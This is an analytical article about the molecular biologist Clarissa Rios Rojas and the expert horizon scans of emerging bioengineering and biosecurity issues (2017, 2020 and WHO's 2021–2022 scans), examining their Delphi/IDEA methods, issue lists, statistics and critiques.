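# Clarissa Rios Rojas and the horizon scans of emerging issues in bioengineering and biosecurity

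## Rios Rojas, horizon scanning and the first bioengineering scan (to 2018)

Clarissa Rios Rojas (born 1984) is a Peruvian molecular biologist who left laboratory research for science advice. She now works at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, mainly on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Before that she was a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). She was one of 36 people who wrote *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), which lists twenty developments in bioengineering that deserved attention before they became widely known. She was also among the experts for a scan that used the same method, published by the World Health Organization in 2022.

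A horizon scan is a structured search for developments that are not yet widely noticed but could be very important. Bioengineering is a good candidate because it is changing quickly across medicine, farming and industry, and because some of it is dual-use research, which is intended to be beneficial but could be misused to do harm. A regulator or treaty body that hears of a development early has time to prepare.

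Luke Kemp led the 2020 bioengineering scan. Bonnie Wintle led its predecessor, published in 2017, which Rios Rojas did not co-author. The scans used a procedure that William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, had developed for nature conservation.

### From molecular biology to disarmament

Rios Rojas studied biology and genetics at San Marcos University in Peru (2008), biomedicine at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden (2010) and molecular biology at the University of Queensland in Australia (2017), according to the *Member Profile* published by OWSD, an organisation for women scientists in developing countries. Her papers from the Queensland years are about germ cells in the developing mouse testis. In *Clarissa Rios Rojas* (2020), a portrait by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, she said that the birth of the first gene-edited babies in China in 2018 was part of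 what led her to look for work that combined science with policy advice.

By then she already had experience in government. The World Science Forum's *Dr Clarissa Jazmin Rios Rojas* (2017) lists her at OEFA, the environmental enforcement agency of Peru's environment ministry, where she worked on involving citizens, particularly women, in environmental monitoring. After her doctorate, she worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, and at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The World Science Forum listed both jobs as past experience for its 2019 forum. In 2018 she attended a workshop on cooperation and assistance under the BWC.

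She joined CSER in March 2020, according to the Policy Center portrait, and CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020) introduced her as a research associate that October. The centre studies catastrophes that could destroy humanity or leave it little chance of recovery, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. She described her job as being "the bridge between research and policy makers". The workshop for the 2020 scan took place in October 2019, before she joined CSER, which matters for the question of credit. The paper gives her affiliation as Ekpa'Palek, the mentoring charity she founded for young Latin Americans.

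Rios Rojas moved to the UN later. In December 2022 CSER was still reporting on her talks, in *Clarissa Rios Rojas speaks at the World Science Forum* (2022). By 20 November 2024 the title slide of her presentation *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) listed her as a Political Affairs Officer in the unit that supports the treaty.

### What a horizon scan is for

*Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) defines horizon scanning as the systematic search for threats and opportunities "that are currently poorly recognized". A scan produces a short set of issues, each being one specific development together with its implications.

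Horizon scanning differs from probabilistic forecasting, in which a forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a well-defined question and can later compare them with the outcome. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives the example of a disease's prevalence in five years' time. Horizon scanners do not give such probabilities. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, issues were scored from 1 (well known or unlikely to have substantial effects) to 1,000 (poorly known and likely to have substantial effects). A widely expected development therefore scores low, even if it is certain to happen. Because a high score combines likelihood, obscurity and size of effect, the likelihood cannot be recovered from it. One can later check whether an issue came about, but not whether the panel had the right degree of confidence in it.

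Horizon scans give people more time to respond to emerging issues. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, describe an example from conservation. In 2012 very few conservation practitioners had heard of synthetic biology. A conservation scan the following year flagged gene editing as a way to control invasive species and disease-carrying insects, and research on both soon accelerated. Wintle and colleagues do not claim that the scan caused this, but they cite more direct uses of scans. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has drawn on the conservation scans in its strategic planning, and a similar exercise in Antarctic science contributed to roadmaps that guided national investment.

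### The Delphi technique and the IDEA protocol

Scans of this type rely on expert elicitation, which means collecting and combining experts' judgements by a fixed procedure when data are lacking. In the best-known procedure, the Delphi technique, each expert makes a judgement alone and anonymously, sees a summary of what the others think, and judges again, for as many rounds as the organisers want. The organisers then combine the judgements from the last round mathematically.

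The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a recent form of Delphi. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) explain it in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for doctors who plan trials in rare diseases. Each expert investigates the question alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert makes a private estimate in light of the discussion, and an analyst combines the estimates. In standard use, the experts estimate quantities. Each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, then states how confident they are, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the truth lies inside the range. In a horizon scan, experts follow the same steps but give only one score per issue, with no range or statement of confidence.

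Scores stay anonymous in both rounds, and nobody tries to bring the group to consensus because, according to Kemp and colleagues, peer pressure and group dynamics can distort individual judgements. In an open vote, people may follow the most senior person, but Jiang and colleagues cite research in which neither publication record nor years of experience predicted accuracy well. Under IDEA, participants use discussion to share evidence and make sure they mean the same thing by the same words. Some other protocols do aim for consensus, including the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes alongside Delphi. A drawback of not seeking consensus is that an average can hide deep disagreement.

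As evidence for the IDEA method, Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which it performed well against prediction markets. Such comparisons need questions with checkable answers, and an issue's suitability for a horizon scan can't be checked in this way. Wintle and colleagues report that critics of Delphi say it confuses opinion with systematic prediction and gives the results false precision. Wintle and colleagues reply that they only want to put order into qualitative judgements. Their view that the method's benefits carry over seems reasonable, but they present it as something they "believe" rather than something they have shown.

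### The model from conservation

Sutherland's group ran its first global scan of conservation issues in 2009 and has repeated it every year since. In the second scan, 158 people helped to produce 71 candidate issues. Panel members voted on these and noted which they had already heard of, then met to discuss them and voted again to choose 15. Sutherland and colleagues published the method in 2011 and recommended it for fields well beyond conservation. The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) puts the annual budget at just £9,000. In it, the team recommends choosing specific issues, such as lionfish colonising the Atlantic, because general questions that many people have already heard of give people nothing to act on.

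In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the group's 15 topics from 2009. They judged that five had had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, six had had moderate effects, one had had a low effect, and three had not emerged. This is a respectable result, but the group was assessing its own work, and the count alone cannot show whether a few well-read people talking together would have done as well without the procedure.

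### The 2017 scan

Wintle, then at CSER, applied the method to bioengineering at a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, when Rios Rojas was finishing her doctorate in Australia. The journal *eLife* published the results a year later. The 27 participants were all based in the UK or the US and had backgrounds in academia, industry, security and policy.

Each participant submitted two to five issues. To keep these comparable, the organisers circulated an example framed at five levels of detail. Level 1, dual-use research as a whole, was too broad to be useful, and level 5, a single symposium on one branch of it, "gain-of-function" experiments, was too narrow. The target was level 3, the changing regulation of those experiments. After merging duplicates, the organisers circulated a long list of 70 issues without names attached.

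Participants then scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for suitability, a blend of plausibility, novelty and potential impact on society over roughly the next 20 years. They also ticked whether they had heard of it, and the share who had served as its novelty score (the lower the share, the more novel the issue). Since some people score generously and others harshly, the organisers converted each score *x* into a z-score:

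*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* is the person's average score and *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of their scores. Suppose one participant averages 700 with a spread of 100, and another averages 300 with a spread of 200. An 800 from the first and a 500 from the second both become +1, so they count equally.

The long list was ranked by average z-score and cut to 34 issues, though participants could rescue issues that were about to drop out. Each remaining issue went to two or three investigators, who generally did not specialise in it and had not proposed it. At the workshop, the group discussed each issue and everyone scored them again in private. The group then merged two of the top 20 issues, which made room for the one ranked 21st, and voted to replace "brain–machine interfaces" with a slightly lower-ranked issue. Participants decided that connecting brains to computers fell outside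 Wintle and colleagues' definition of biological engineering, which was the application of ideas and techniques from engineering to biological systems. Kemp's group later chose a wider definition.

The participants agreed less than the paper's wording suggests. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in the first-round scores with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.150. They call this substantial. Chance would almost never produce a value that high, but it is still low, and the median correlation between any two participants' rankings was only 0.112. Because individual opinions differed so much, the choice of panel matters a good deal, as Wintle and colleagues acknowledge.

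The final 20 issues appeared unranked, because their scores were so close, in three time bands:

| Time band | Issues |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Artificial photosynthesis and carbon capture for biofuels; enhanced photosynthesis for crops; new approaches to gene drives; human genome editing; accelerating defence agency research |
| 5–10 years | 3D-printed body parts and tissue engineering; microbiome-based therapies; vaccines and therapies from plants; illegal drugs from engineered organisms; reassigned codons as genetic firewalls; automated biological design; biology as an information science; information security and bio-automation; effects of the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources; corporate espionage and biocrime |
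| Over 10 years | New makers in pharmaceutical markets; platform technologies against pandemics; challenges to taxonomy-based management of biological risk; shifting ownership models; securing the infrastructure of the bioeconomy |

On *human genome editing*, the group expected heritable changes to become a pressing question as the tools improved. It thought universal agreement on a line between treating disease and enhancing people was unlikely, and warned that wealthy parents or states might try to buy advantages for the next generation.

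In the issue on *defence agency research*, the group noted that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supplied almost 60 per cent of US funding for synthetic biology in 2014, about $110 million. One DARPA programme aimed to protect crops by using insects to spread engineered plant viruses, a technique that others could use to attack crops. The group feared that defensive research could create the capabilities it was meant to counter, which would then justify more of the same research.

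Two issues from the middle band concern crime and sabotage. Researchers had already engineered yeast to make opiates. Yields were too low to be useful to criminals, but the group expected them to rise, and a few cells are enough to start a new culture. The issue on *information security and bio-automation* covered robotic "cloud labs" that turn digital sequences into DNA with decreasing human oversight. An attacker might alter a sequence file so that researchers unknowingly make something harmful. DNA could also carry an attack on a computer. A team at the University of Washington had shown this, but only against a weakness the team had first planted in the software.

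Among the long-term issues, *platform technologies* were systems for diagnosis, vaccines and treatment that scientists could quickly adapt to new diseases, instead of building tools for one pathogen at a time. *Taxonomy* concerned safety and security rules, which largely rely on lists of named organisms. Such lists work poorly for a virus assembled from several relatives, which has no obvious name, and for the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*, which has mostly harmless strains and a few dangerous ones. The group wanted the lists to cover what an organism can do as well as its identity.

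The time bands reflect an issue's "relevance" rather than a predicted date. Wintle and colleagues call relevance subjective and fuzzy, and use it to mean how directly, and so how soon, an issue could interact with risks to society. Issues that work indirectly, for instance through markets or infrastructure, tended to fall in the last band. The taxonomy issue is in that band even though US regulators had already begun to rewrite their rules for *Bacillus cereus*.

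These are also not the 20 most important issues in the field, because the group dropped some candidates that were too broad or too far-fetched and others that bioengineers already discussed widely. One widely discussed issue it dropped was the extreme risk from a small group of malicious people with better access to the technology, which many biosecurity specialists would rank among the greatest dangers. The selection also leaned towards medicine, which surprised Wintle and colleagues because more of the participants worked on food, farming and the environment.

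They had deliberately left out policy-makers to keep the exercise close to research, and suggested including them in a follow-up. They also wanted the scan repeated regularly, perhaps every two years, with participants from other parts of the world, particularly China.

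## How the 2020 scan was made and what it listed (2019–2020)

Kemp's group repeated the 2017 exercise with more people from more places. The 38 participants came from six continents, and half of them had taken part the first time. The group also took a wider view of bioengineering, including implanted devices and outside influences on the field, such as who pays for the research. The work culminated in a workshop in Cambridge in October 2019, which was CSER's second on the subject, according to its *Four Month Report October 2019* (2020). The paper appeared in *eLife* in May 2020.

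### From 83 issues to 41

A small panel recruited the participants, looking for a balance between plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity, and for roughly equal numbers of newcomers and people who had taken part in 2017. Each participant was to submit two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact". The organisers again asked for narrow issues. After they merged the duplicates, they had a long list of 83.

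Participants then had about three weeks to score every issue for suitability, this time from 0 to 1,000. Each participant had to give every issue a different score, even if they thought some were equally suitable. They again ticked the issues they had heard of and could add comments, which led the organisers to merge eight more issues into four.

As in 2017, the organisers converted the scores to z-scores before averaging them. This can change the order of the issues, as an invented example with two participants and three issues shows:

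| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| B's score | 300 | 500 | 100 |
| Average score | 600 | 650 | 400 |
| A's z-score | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| B's z-score | 0 | +1.22 | −1.22 |
| Average z-score | +0.61 | +0.61 | −1.22 |

A prefers issue 1 to issue 2 by 100 points, and B prefers issue 2 to issue 1 by 200. Issue 2 has the higher raw average, but only because B uses a range twice as wide. A's scores have a standard deviation of about 82 and B's of about 163, so when each score is divided by that scorer's standard deviation, the two preferences are equally strong and the issues tie. However, z-scores also remove any absolute judgement, such as B giving low scores because the whole list seemed weak.

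The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score and kept the top 41 as the short list.

Kemp and colleagues considered and rejected two changes to the scoring. One was to score plausibility, novelty and impact separately, which they thought would burden participants for little gain. The other was to ask participants how uncertain they were. They argued that experts judge their own uncertainty poorly and that asking might encourage overconfidence. They also wanted the results to be comparable with those of 2017. These choices are defensible, but they leave readers unable to tell from the scores whether an issue did well because participants thought it likely or because they thought it would have a large impact if it happened.

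Kemp's group did add devil's advocates, an idea they took from a 2010 article by Paul Goodwin and George Wright. The article noted that most forecasting methods are bad at picking up improbable events with very large effects, and that Delphi works better for these events if someone is assigned to argue for them. Kemp's group asked two participants to propose more speculative and transformative issues at the start, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The rest of the group did not know who they were.

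### The workshop

The organisers sent out the short list on 13 September 2019, less than four weeks before the workshop. At least two participants, called "cynics", researched each issue in more depth, so at least three people, including the proposer, knew the subject well.

On 9 October, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge. Sutherland chaired the discussion, and Kemp and Anna Roessing, a researcher at the University of Bath, took notes. The group discussed each of the 41 issues for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed an issue had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken, which gave the cynics a chance to introduce it more neutrally. Everyone then scored the issue again in private.

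The organisers calculated new z-scores and took the top 20. Participants had time to propose changes to this list and made none, whereas the 2017 group had swapped one issue for another. When the journal's reviewers asked why the list stopped at 20, Kemp and colleagues replied that the workshop had agreed on the number, partly because the top 20 and the bottom 20 had clearly different scores while scores within the top 20 were close. This is a good reason for leaving the final list unranked but a weaker one for stopping at 20, since the two halves of almost any ranked list will differ.

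### What Rios Rojas did

The initials CR-R appear among those of the recruiting panel. Kemp and colleagues describe this panel as six experts but give seven sets of initials, which match Edward Perello, Piers Millett, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rios Rojas, Catherine Rhodes, Lalitha Sundaram and Bonnie Wintle. So Rios Rojas helped decide who took part. The choice of participants has a real influence on the outcome when individual opinions differ as much as they did in 2017, though she shared that choice with six other people.

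The paper's statement of contributions credits Rios Rojas with investigation, methodology, drafting and revising. All 36 authors are credited with investigation and all but two with drafting, so those two credits reveal little about her particular role. Only seven are credited with methodology: Rios Rojas, four others from the recruiting panel, Kemp and Sutherland. Only Kemp and Sutherland are credited with conceiving the project and analysing the scores. Authorship came with taking part, since the organisers told participants at the outset that they would be co-authors.

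Kemp and colleagues list Rios Rojas's affiliations as CSER, which she joined only after the workshop, and Ekpa'Palek in Huacho, Peru. Her speaker profile for the 2019 World Science Forum lists only Ekpa'Palek and the Global Young Academy, an international body of early-career researchers. When CSER introduced her as a new staff member in early 2020, it said she had "also contributed to our 2019 Bioengineering Horizon Scan".

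Rios Rojas was probably one of the 13 people who could not attend the workshop. Kemp and colleagues do not name the 25 who came, but they say that the workshop lost its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. Rios Rojas is Peruvian and the only author with an address in Peru. No particular issue can be traced to her, because the published score sheets are anonymous and the paper does not say who proposed what.

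### The twenty issues

Kemp and colleagues sorted the final issues into the same three time bands as in 2017:

| Time band | Issues |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Access to biotechnology through outsourcing, for instance to automated "cloud labs"; crops for changing climates; designing proteins for a chosen function; philanthropy shaping bioscience research agendas; state and international regulation of DNA databases |
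| 5–10 years | Agricultural gene drives (engineered genes that spread through wild populations); neuronal probes that could add new senses; distributed development and manufacture of medicines; engineered phage therapy (viruses that kill bacteria); human genomics converging with computing; microbiome engineering in agriculture; plants that clean contaminated soil; edible vaccines grown in plants; personalised medicine such as cell therapies |
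| Over 10 years | Bio-based production of materials; live plants that release chemical signals to protect crops; malicious use of advanced neurochemistry; enhanced carbon sequestration; replacement organs from engineered pigs; governance of cognitive enhancement |

Only one of the twenty issues, the malicious use of neurochemistry, mentions misuse in its title. Several others also raise security concerns. For example, a cloud lab's operators may run an experiment without knowing its purpose, and protein design could produce new toxins as well as new drugs. But most of the list concerns food, medicine and the environment.

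Workshop participants also raised seven broader themes that they judged too imprecise to count as issues. The first was money and politics. Participants worried that research funded by armed forces, companies or philanthropists is less accountable than research funded by civilian government. (The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a philanthropic body, paid for the scan. Kemp and colleagues disclose this and state that the funders had no role in the scan's design.) Another theme was the need for better ethical and regulatory frameworks, which applied to most of the issues on the list. A third was climate change, both as a reason to engineer crops and carbon-absorbing organisms and as a source of new problems, such as tropical diseases spreading to new regions.

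The fourth theme was the step from laboratory to field, where worries about releasing engineered organisms had already held back genetically modified crops. The fifth was inequality. Expensive treatments may go mainly to the rich, although cheaper and more local drug manufacture could reduce the gap. Participants also expected much of the progress in bioengineering to come from combining it with fields such as neuroscience and artificial intelligence, which makes it harder for any one regulator to oversee. The last theme was deliberate misuse by states and others.

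Kemp and colleagues say that the 2020 issues "differ substantially" from those of 2017 because the definition was wider, half of the participants were new, and the world had changed. The wider definition cannot explain much of the difference, because by their own count it added only two issues, neuronal probes and cognitive enhancement. The scoring also put the 2017 issues at a disadvantage, because participants were supposed to reward novelty and half of them had helped to write the previous list.

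The two lists overlap more than this suggests. Kemp and colleagues point out that both cover replacement organs and the spread of drug manufacture beyond the big companies. Gene drives, microbiomes and vaccines grown in plants also appear on both lists, usually with a narrower focus in the second.

### How well the procedure worked

The paper includes most of the figures that let an outsider test the procedure because the reviewers asked for them. These figures show that eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first of the two rounds of scoring. Kemp and colleagues say this suggests that the discussion changed people's minds.

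It may have been, but the voters had also changed, from 38 people to 25. Separating the two effects would require comparing the 25 people's second-round scores with their own first-round scores, and the paper does not include that comparison. A random draw of 20 issues from the short list of 41 would be expected to include about ten from outside the first-round top 20, and the actual number was eleven. Among the issues that reached the workshop, a high rank in the first round therefore gave no visible advantage in the second.

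This could mean that ten minutes of informed discussion was a much better guide than a first impression, or that first-round scores were mostly noise once the weakest issues had gone. Either way, the first cut removed half of the long list based on first impressions, and some of the discarded issues might have done well if they had been discussed.

The procedure did little to select for novelty. On average, 69 per cent of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list, compared with 71 per cent for the short list. The published percentages fit a total of 34 people, so four of the 38 participants seem not to have answered the question. Issues familiar to most of the panel may still be new to ministers or journalists, who are part of the scan's intended audience.

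Kemp and colleagues call the devil's advocates "a useful addition". The two advocates who proposed issues put forward nine between them, of which six reached the short list and four the final list. Kemp and colleagues say that, with 38 participants and 20 places, one would expect about one successful issue from every two people. This comparison overstates the advocates' success, because they proposed more issues each than most participants did. A fairer comparison is by issue, with four of the advocates' nine succeeding (44 per cent) against 20 of 83 overall (24 per cent). Their rate is still higher, but a random draw of 20 issues from the 83 would include at least four of their nine about one time in seven.

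The evidence that their issues were more novel is even weaker. On average, 68 per cent of participants had heard of them, compared with 70 per cent for all issues. Kemp and colleagues get a figure of 61 per cent by leaving out the advocates' two best-known issues, but any set of issues looks more novel without its best-known members. There are no figures on whether the two advocates who argued against the majority at the workshop made a difference.

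### The case against Delphi

Like Wintle's group before them, Kemp and colleagues discuss the objection that Delphi gives opinions a false precision, citing Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975). An average z-score from dozens of anonymous score sheets only summarises what the scorers thought that autumn, although it looks like a measurement.

Kemp and colleagues accept that the results are subjective. They argue that where data are lacking, expert judgement is all there is, and that it is better to collect it in a structured way than casually, since structure has been found to improve group judgement. They concede that Delphi is hard to evaluate because researchers apply it so inconsistently, but call the existing evaluations promising. Their main example is a 2011 review that found the results of a long-running Delphi study of the health sector accurate for 14 of 18 issues.

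The first half of this reply is stronger than the second. A panel can reach a rate like 14 out of 18 by predicting things that most informed people already expect, which a horizon scan is meant to avoid. The count also lacks a comparison group, as did the conservation scanners' review of their own 2009 topics. Kemp and colleagues are also inconsistent about prediction markets. They write in one place that the IDEA protocol "performed well relative to" such markets and in another that structured approaches "outperform" them, citing the same study both times.

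Kemp and colleagues left the 20 issues unranked and used broad time bands to avoid suggesting more precision than they had. They also published the anonymous score sheets so that others could check the arithmetic. A record of how earlier scans had turned out would help most to guard against false confidence. When the reviewers asked whether the 2017 issues had come into effect, Kemp and colleagues gave a few examples but said a comprehensive analysis would need a separate method and a separate article.

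### Who was missing

A panel of seven people, all of whom co-wrote the paper, invited the participants, and half of the participants came from the previous scan. The reviewers called the participants "self-selected experts". This is not quite accurate, since they were invited, but a group recruited this way will tend to share some blind spots. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the issues reflect the people who took part, most of whom had a background in developed economies.

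The range of countries was wider than in 2017, though less so than it first appears. Kemp and colleagues count 13 countries but name 14, and for the workshop they count ten but name 11. Six of the 14, including Germany, Chile and Malaysia, do not appear in any author's address, so the count seems to reflect where people came from more than where they worked. All but four of the 36 authors list an address in the UK or the US. China is not among the countries named, although Wintle and colleagues had particularly wanted to include it.

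The group was better balanced by gender and discipline. Of the 38 participants, 21 were men and 17 were women, and the 25 at the workshop included 12 men and 13 women. Fifteen of the 38 came from the humanities and social sciences, a higher proportion than in 2017.

Kemp and colleagues say that their group under-represented industry, communities and policy-makers. The authors with company addresses work mainly for small firms and consultancies, and none works for a large drug or seed company. Only one author, Christopher Simuntala of Zambia's National Biosafety Authority, lists a regulator as his address. The workshop had no participant from Zambia, so he was probably absent when the group repeatedly discussed the need for better regulation. Kemp and colleagues' suggestions for future work include a separate scan focused on policy, with regulators more closely involved.

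## How the scan was received, and the WHO scan that followed (2020–2026)

Kemp's group hoped the scan would prompt discussion among researchers, policy-makers and the public. It has since had some publicity, a reprint and some citations, and two scans for the World Health Organization (WHO) used its method. There is no sign that it changed a decision by any government, regulator or treaty body.

### Publicity, a reprint and citations

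Cambridge publicised the scan in February 2021, nine months after it appeared, in *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021). The article was mainly about another project Kemp had led, which involved many of the same experts. In that project, 41 people from universities, industry and government submitted 450 questions about Britain's biological security and then voted on the 80 most urgent. Kemp described the twenty bioengineering issues as running from the "promising to the petrifying", and spoke of "brain-altering bioweapons" and mass surveillance through DNA databases, which are two of the darkest issues on the list and not typical of it.

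Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) published the questions as *80 questions for UK biological security*. Eight of the paper's 39 authors had also co-written the bioengineering scan, but Rios Rojas was not one of the 39.

In 2024 SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted the scan by Kemp and colleagues in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Their introductory note calls it "one of the largest and most significant pieces" of horizon scanning and expert elicitation in the field. Both editors come from CSER, as do Kemp and several of his co-authors, so the praise is not independent.

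Some later citations treat the scan as an example of a method. Matsuo, Hagino and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation*, urge synthetic biologists in Japan to think early about the social effects of their work. They mention two academic horizon scans, apparently those of Kemp's and Wintle's groups, in a single sentence. WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022) instead cites the scan for one of its issues, genetic surveillance by states and police. Kemp was the consultant for that report, so this was in effect a self-citation.

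Being cited doesn't mean that the scan influenced a policy decision. CSER had every reason to advertise any such influence, but the scan is not among the six attempts to shape policy that *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024) describes. Those six include a parliamentary group on future generations, advice to Britain's Cabinet Office and work on the BWC. The omission isn't conclusive evidence that the scan lacked influence, because the text dates from July 2021, only 14 months after the scan, and Rios Rojas and her colleagues warn that policy influence is difficult to track.

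### How WHO took up the method

One of the six cases is CSER's work for WHO, whose Science Division set up a foresight function in 2020. According to Rios Rojas and colleagues, CSER looked for openings like this through its contacts and reviewed methods that might suit the organisation. It then designed a system with WHO through workshops and interviews, and coached staff through its first use. Kemp was a consultant, so the method probably reached WHO more through him and his colleagues than through the *eLife* paper.

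The first scan, *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, came out in 2021 and dealt with dual-use research, against a background of experiments such as the synthesis of horsepox virus and the creation of bird flu strains that spread between mammals. The experts chose 15 priorities for the next two decades. Two were about governance: building safety into projects at the design stage, and the lack of a global framework for dual-use research. CSER credits the report to Kemp and three WHO staff and does not name the experts, so there is no basis for saying that Rios Rojas took part.

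### The 2022 global health scan

WHO lists Rios Rojas, with her CSER affiliation, among the 16 experts who stayed to the last stage of the second scan. It does not say who proposed which issue, so, as with the 2020 scan, no single issue can be credited to her.

The organisers used the IDEA protocol again. To find experts, they started with people they knew, asked them to recommend others and added names from a short literature review. They invited 33 experts, and the 29 who took part proposed 68 issues. The organisers merged 16 overlapping proposals into six, which left a long list of 58. Participants scored each issue from 1 to 100 and said whether they had heard of it. The organisers then kept the 27 issues with the highest average z-scores.

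Because of COVID-19, the discussion took place in an online forum from 8 to 27 February 2021, with two live sessions of two hours each. Every participant was to research at least two issues that they had not proposed, attend at least one live session and comment on at least half of the short list. After a second round of scoring, the group settled on 15 issues:

| Time band | Issues |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Preparing for pandemics and preventing them; getting vaccines to everyone who needs them; finding new antibiotics with machine learning; phone apps that screen for disease; better-coordinated biobanks; countering false health information; real-world evidence (health data from outside randomised trials) |
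| 5 years or more | Biosensors for diagnosis at the point of care; AI-assisted clinical reasoning; "pull-through" drug development, in which public need steers what companies develop; genetically engineered phage therapy; digital health and surveillance; telemedicine; microbiome-based therapies; migrant health |

None of the 15 issues is about deliberate misuse, but several matter for defence against outbreaks, whatever their cause. On *pandemic preparedness*, WHO cites a review by the US Food and Drug Administration of almost 2,900 trial arms (groups of patients who receive one treatment) for possible COVID-19 drugs. Only about 5 per cent were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. WHO suggests a standing trial that tests several treatments continuously. *Biobanking* concerns the stored samples that laboratories need to identify a new disease and prepare vaccines. There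 were no international quality standards for these samples grounded in peer-reviewed studies. *Disinformation* covers false claims that undermine public health measures, and WHO admits that it is uncertain how well most methods of countering them work.

The closest match with the *eLife* list is engineered phage therapy. Both groups expected it to matter in 5–10 years and thought it faced obstacles such as cost and instability. *Microbiome-based therapies* had appeared under almost the same name in the 2017 scan. This overlap is weak evidence that the earlier groups had chosen well, because WHO gave its participants summaries of both *eLife* scans before they proposed anything, and three of the final 16 participants (Rios Rojas, Wibool Piyawattanametha and Nadia Zahra) had co-written the second.

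The WHO scan did badly on novelty. At least 60 per cent of participants had already heard of each issue that reached the short list. WHO blames Delphi-like methods, citing the same article by Goodwin and Wright that had led Kemp's group to use devil's advocates in 2019. WHO's description of its own procedure mentions no devil's advocates. The scoring may offer a simpler explanation. In 2019 participants' scores were supposed to reflect novelty as well as likelihood and impact, whereas WHO describes its first-round scores as reflecting only impact and plausibility.

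WHO acknowledges this and other limits. It says that 16 experts is a small number and that it would have liked more from regions such as Africa. (All six WHO regions had representatives at the start, but none of the final 16 gives an address in Africa or Latin America.) It also says that the pandemic influenced the results. Scores agreed most closely on pandemic-related issues such as vaccine distribution, which was already widely known to be an issue in early 2021. WHO concludes that the exercise was mainly a way of setting priorities and did not aim "to identify highly novel developments". That is a reasonable aim for a health agency, but horizon scanning usually means looking for such developments.

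### Tucker's criticism

Jason Tucker, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, published *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a critical study of WHO's foresight work, in November 2025. He examined eight reports from 2021 to 2024, including both scans that Kemp worked on, to find out how they present AI and what purpose that serves for WHO.

Tucker read the reports in order, marked every explicit reference to AI or to a branch of it such as machine learning, and sorted the passages using a distinction from earlier work by Paolo Bory and colleagues. A "strong" narrative presents AI as human-like, or as a powerful outside force that policy-makers must tame. A "weak" narrative describes a particular use in a particular setting, and may still be important. He eventually put passages that fitted neither description in a third category, in which AI is an "enabler" of other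 innovations. He coded all the passages himself, by hand, and checked the coding by looking for contrary evidence and discussing it with colleagues.

Tucker's counts total 34 weak passages, 14 enabler passages and only 3 strong ones, two of which have identical wording. The strong passages all come from introductions, where they help explain why the exercise is urgent. Elsewhere, when the reports say what AI could do, they nearly always go on to mention limitations such as poor data or bias. Tucker contrasts this with the common claim that AI will fix health care as a whole. He argues that WHO prefers narrow applications because it is losing influence to technology companies, but its approval still matters when health services decide whether to adopt a specific tool.

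The pattern is clear enough that a second coder would probably have found it too, but Tucker's explanation is not the only one. Participants in a horizon scan are asked for specific issues, so they will name specific uses of AI whatever the organiser wants. The experts for the 2022 scan also finished their discussion in February 2021, when most medical AI consisted of narrow tools. The counts provide little evidence about the scans Kemp worked on, because 30 of the 34 weak passages come from two other reports.

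Tucker's more serious claim is that the experts, though not passive, lend their authority to priorities that WHO already had. WHO chooses the experts, the method and the framing, then publishes the result as its own work and prints the experts' names.

WHO's account of the 2022 scan addresses part of this. The participants proposed the issues themselves and scored them anonymously, so officials could not simply dictate the outcome. WHO also explains how it recruited the participants, and it required them to declare their interests. But Kemp's group published the long list and individual score sheets for the *eLife* scan, and WHO does not, so outsiders cannot see which ideas were dropped. Many of the write-ups also end with something WHO was already doing, such as its new facility for sharing biological samples or its strategy on digital health. In the write-up on phage therapy, however, WHO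 concedes that its action plan against antibiotic resistance did not yet include the treatment.

None of this settles whether WHO steered the panel or the two happened to agree, perhaps because both had spent a year dealing with the pandemic. Tucker worked from finished reports and acknowledges that the negotiations behind them would be worth studying. He does not point to a decision that WHO justified by citing a foresight report. His example of WHO giving legitimacy to an AI tool is a 2021 guide to software that screens for tuberculosis, which did not come from a foresight exercise.

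The advisers' own account gives some support to Tucker's suspicion. Rios Rojas and colleagues write that CSER shared authorship of the two WHO reports "to get buy-in". They also advise researchers to fit their message to the aims and framing of the body they are advising, unless they want to change that framing, which they call "a very tall order". This is sensible advice for getting a hearing, but advisers who follow it are less likely to tell an organisation that its priorities are wrong.

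### Rios Rojas on linking science and policy

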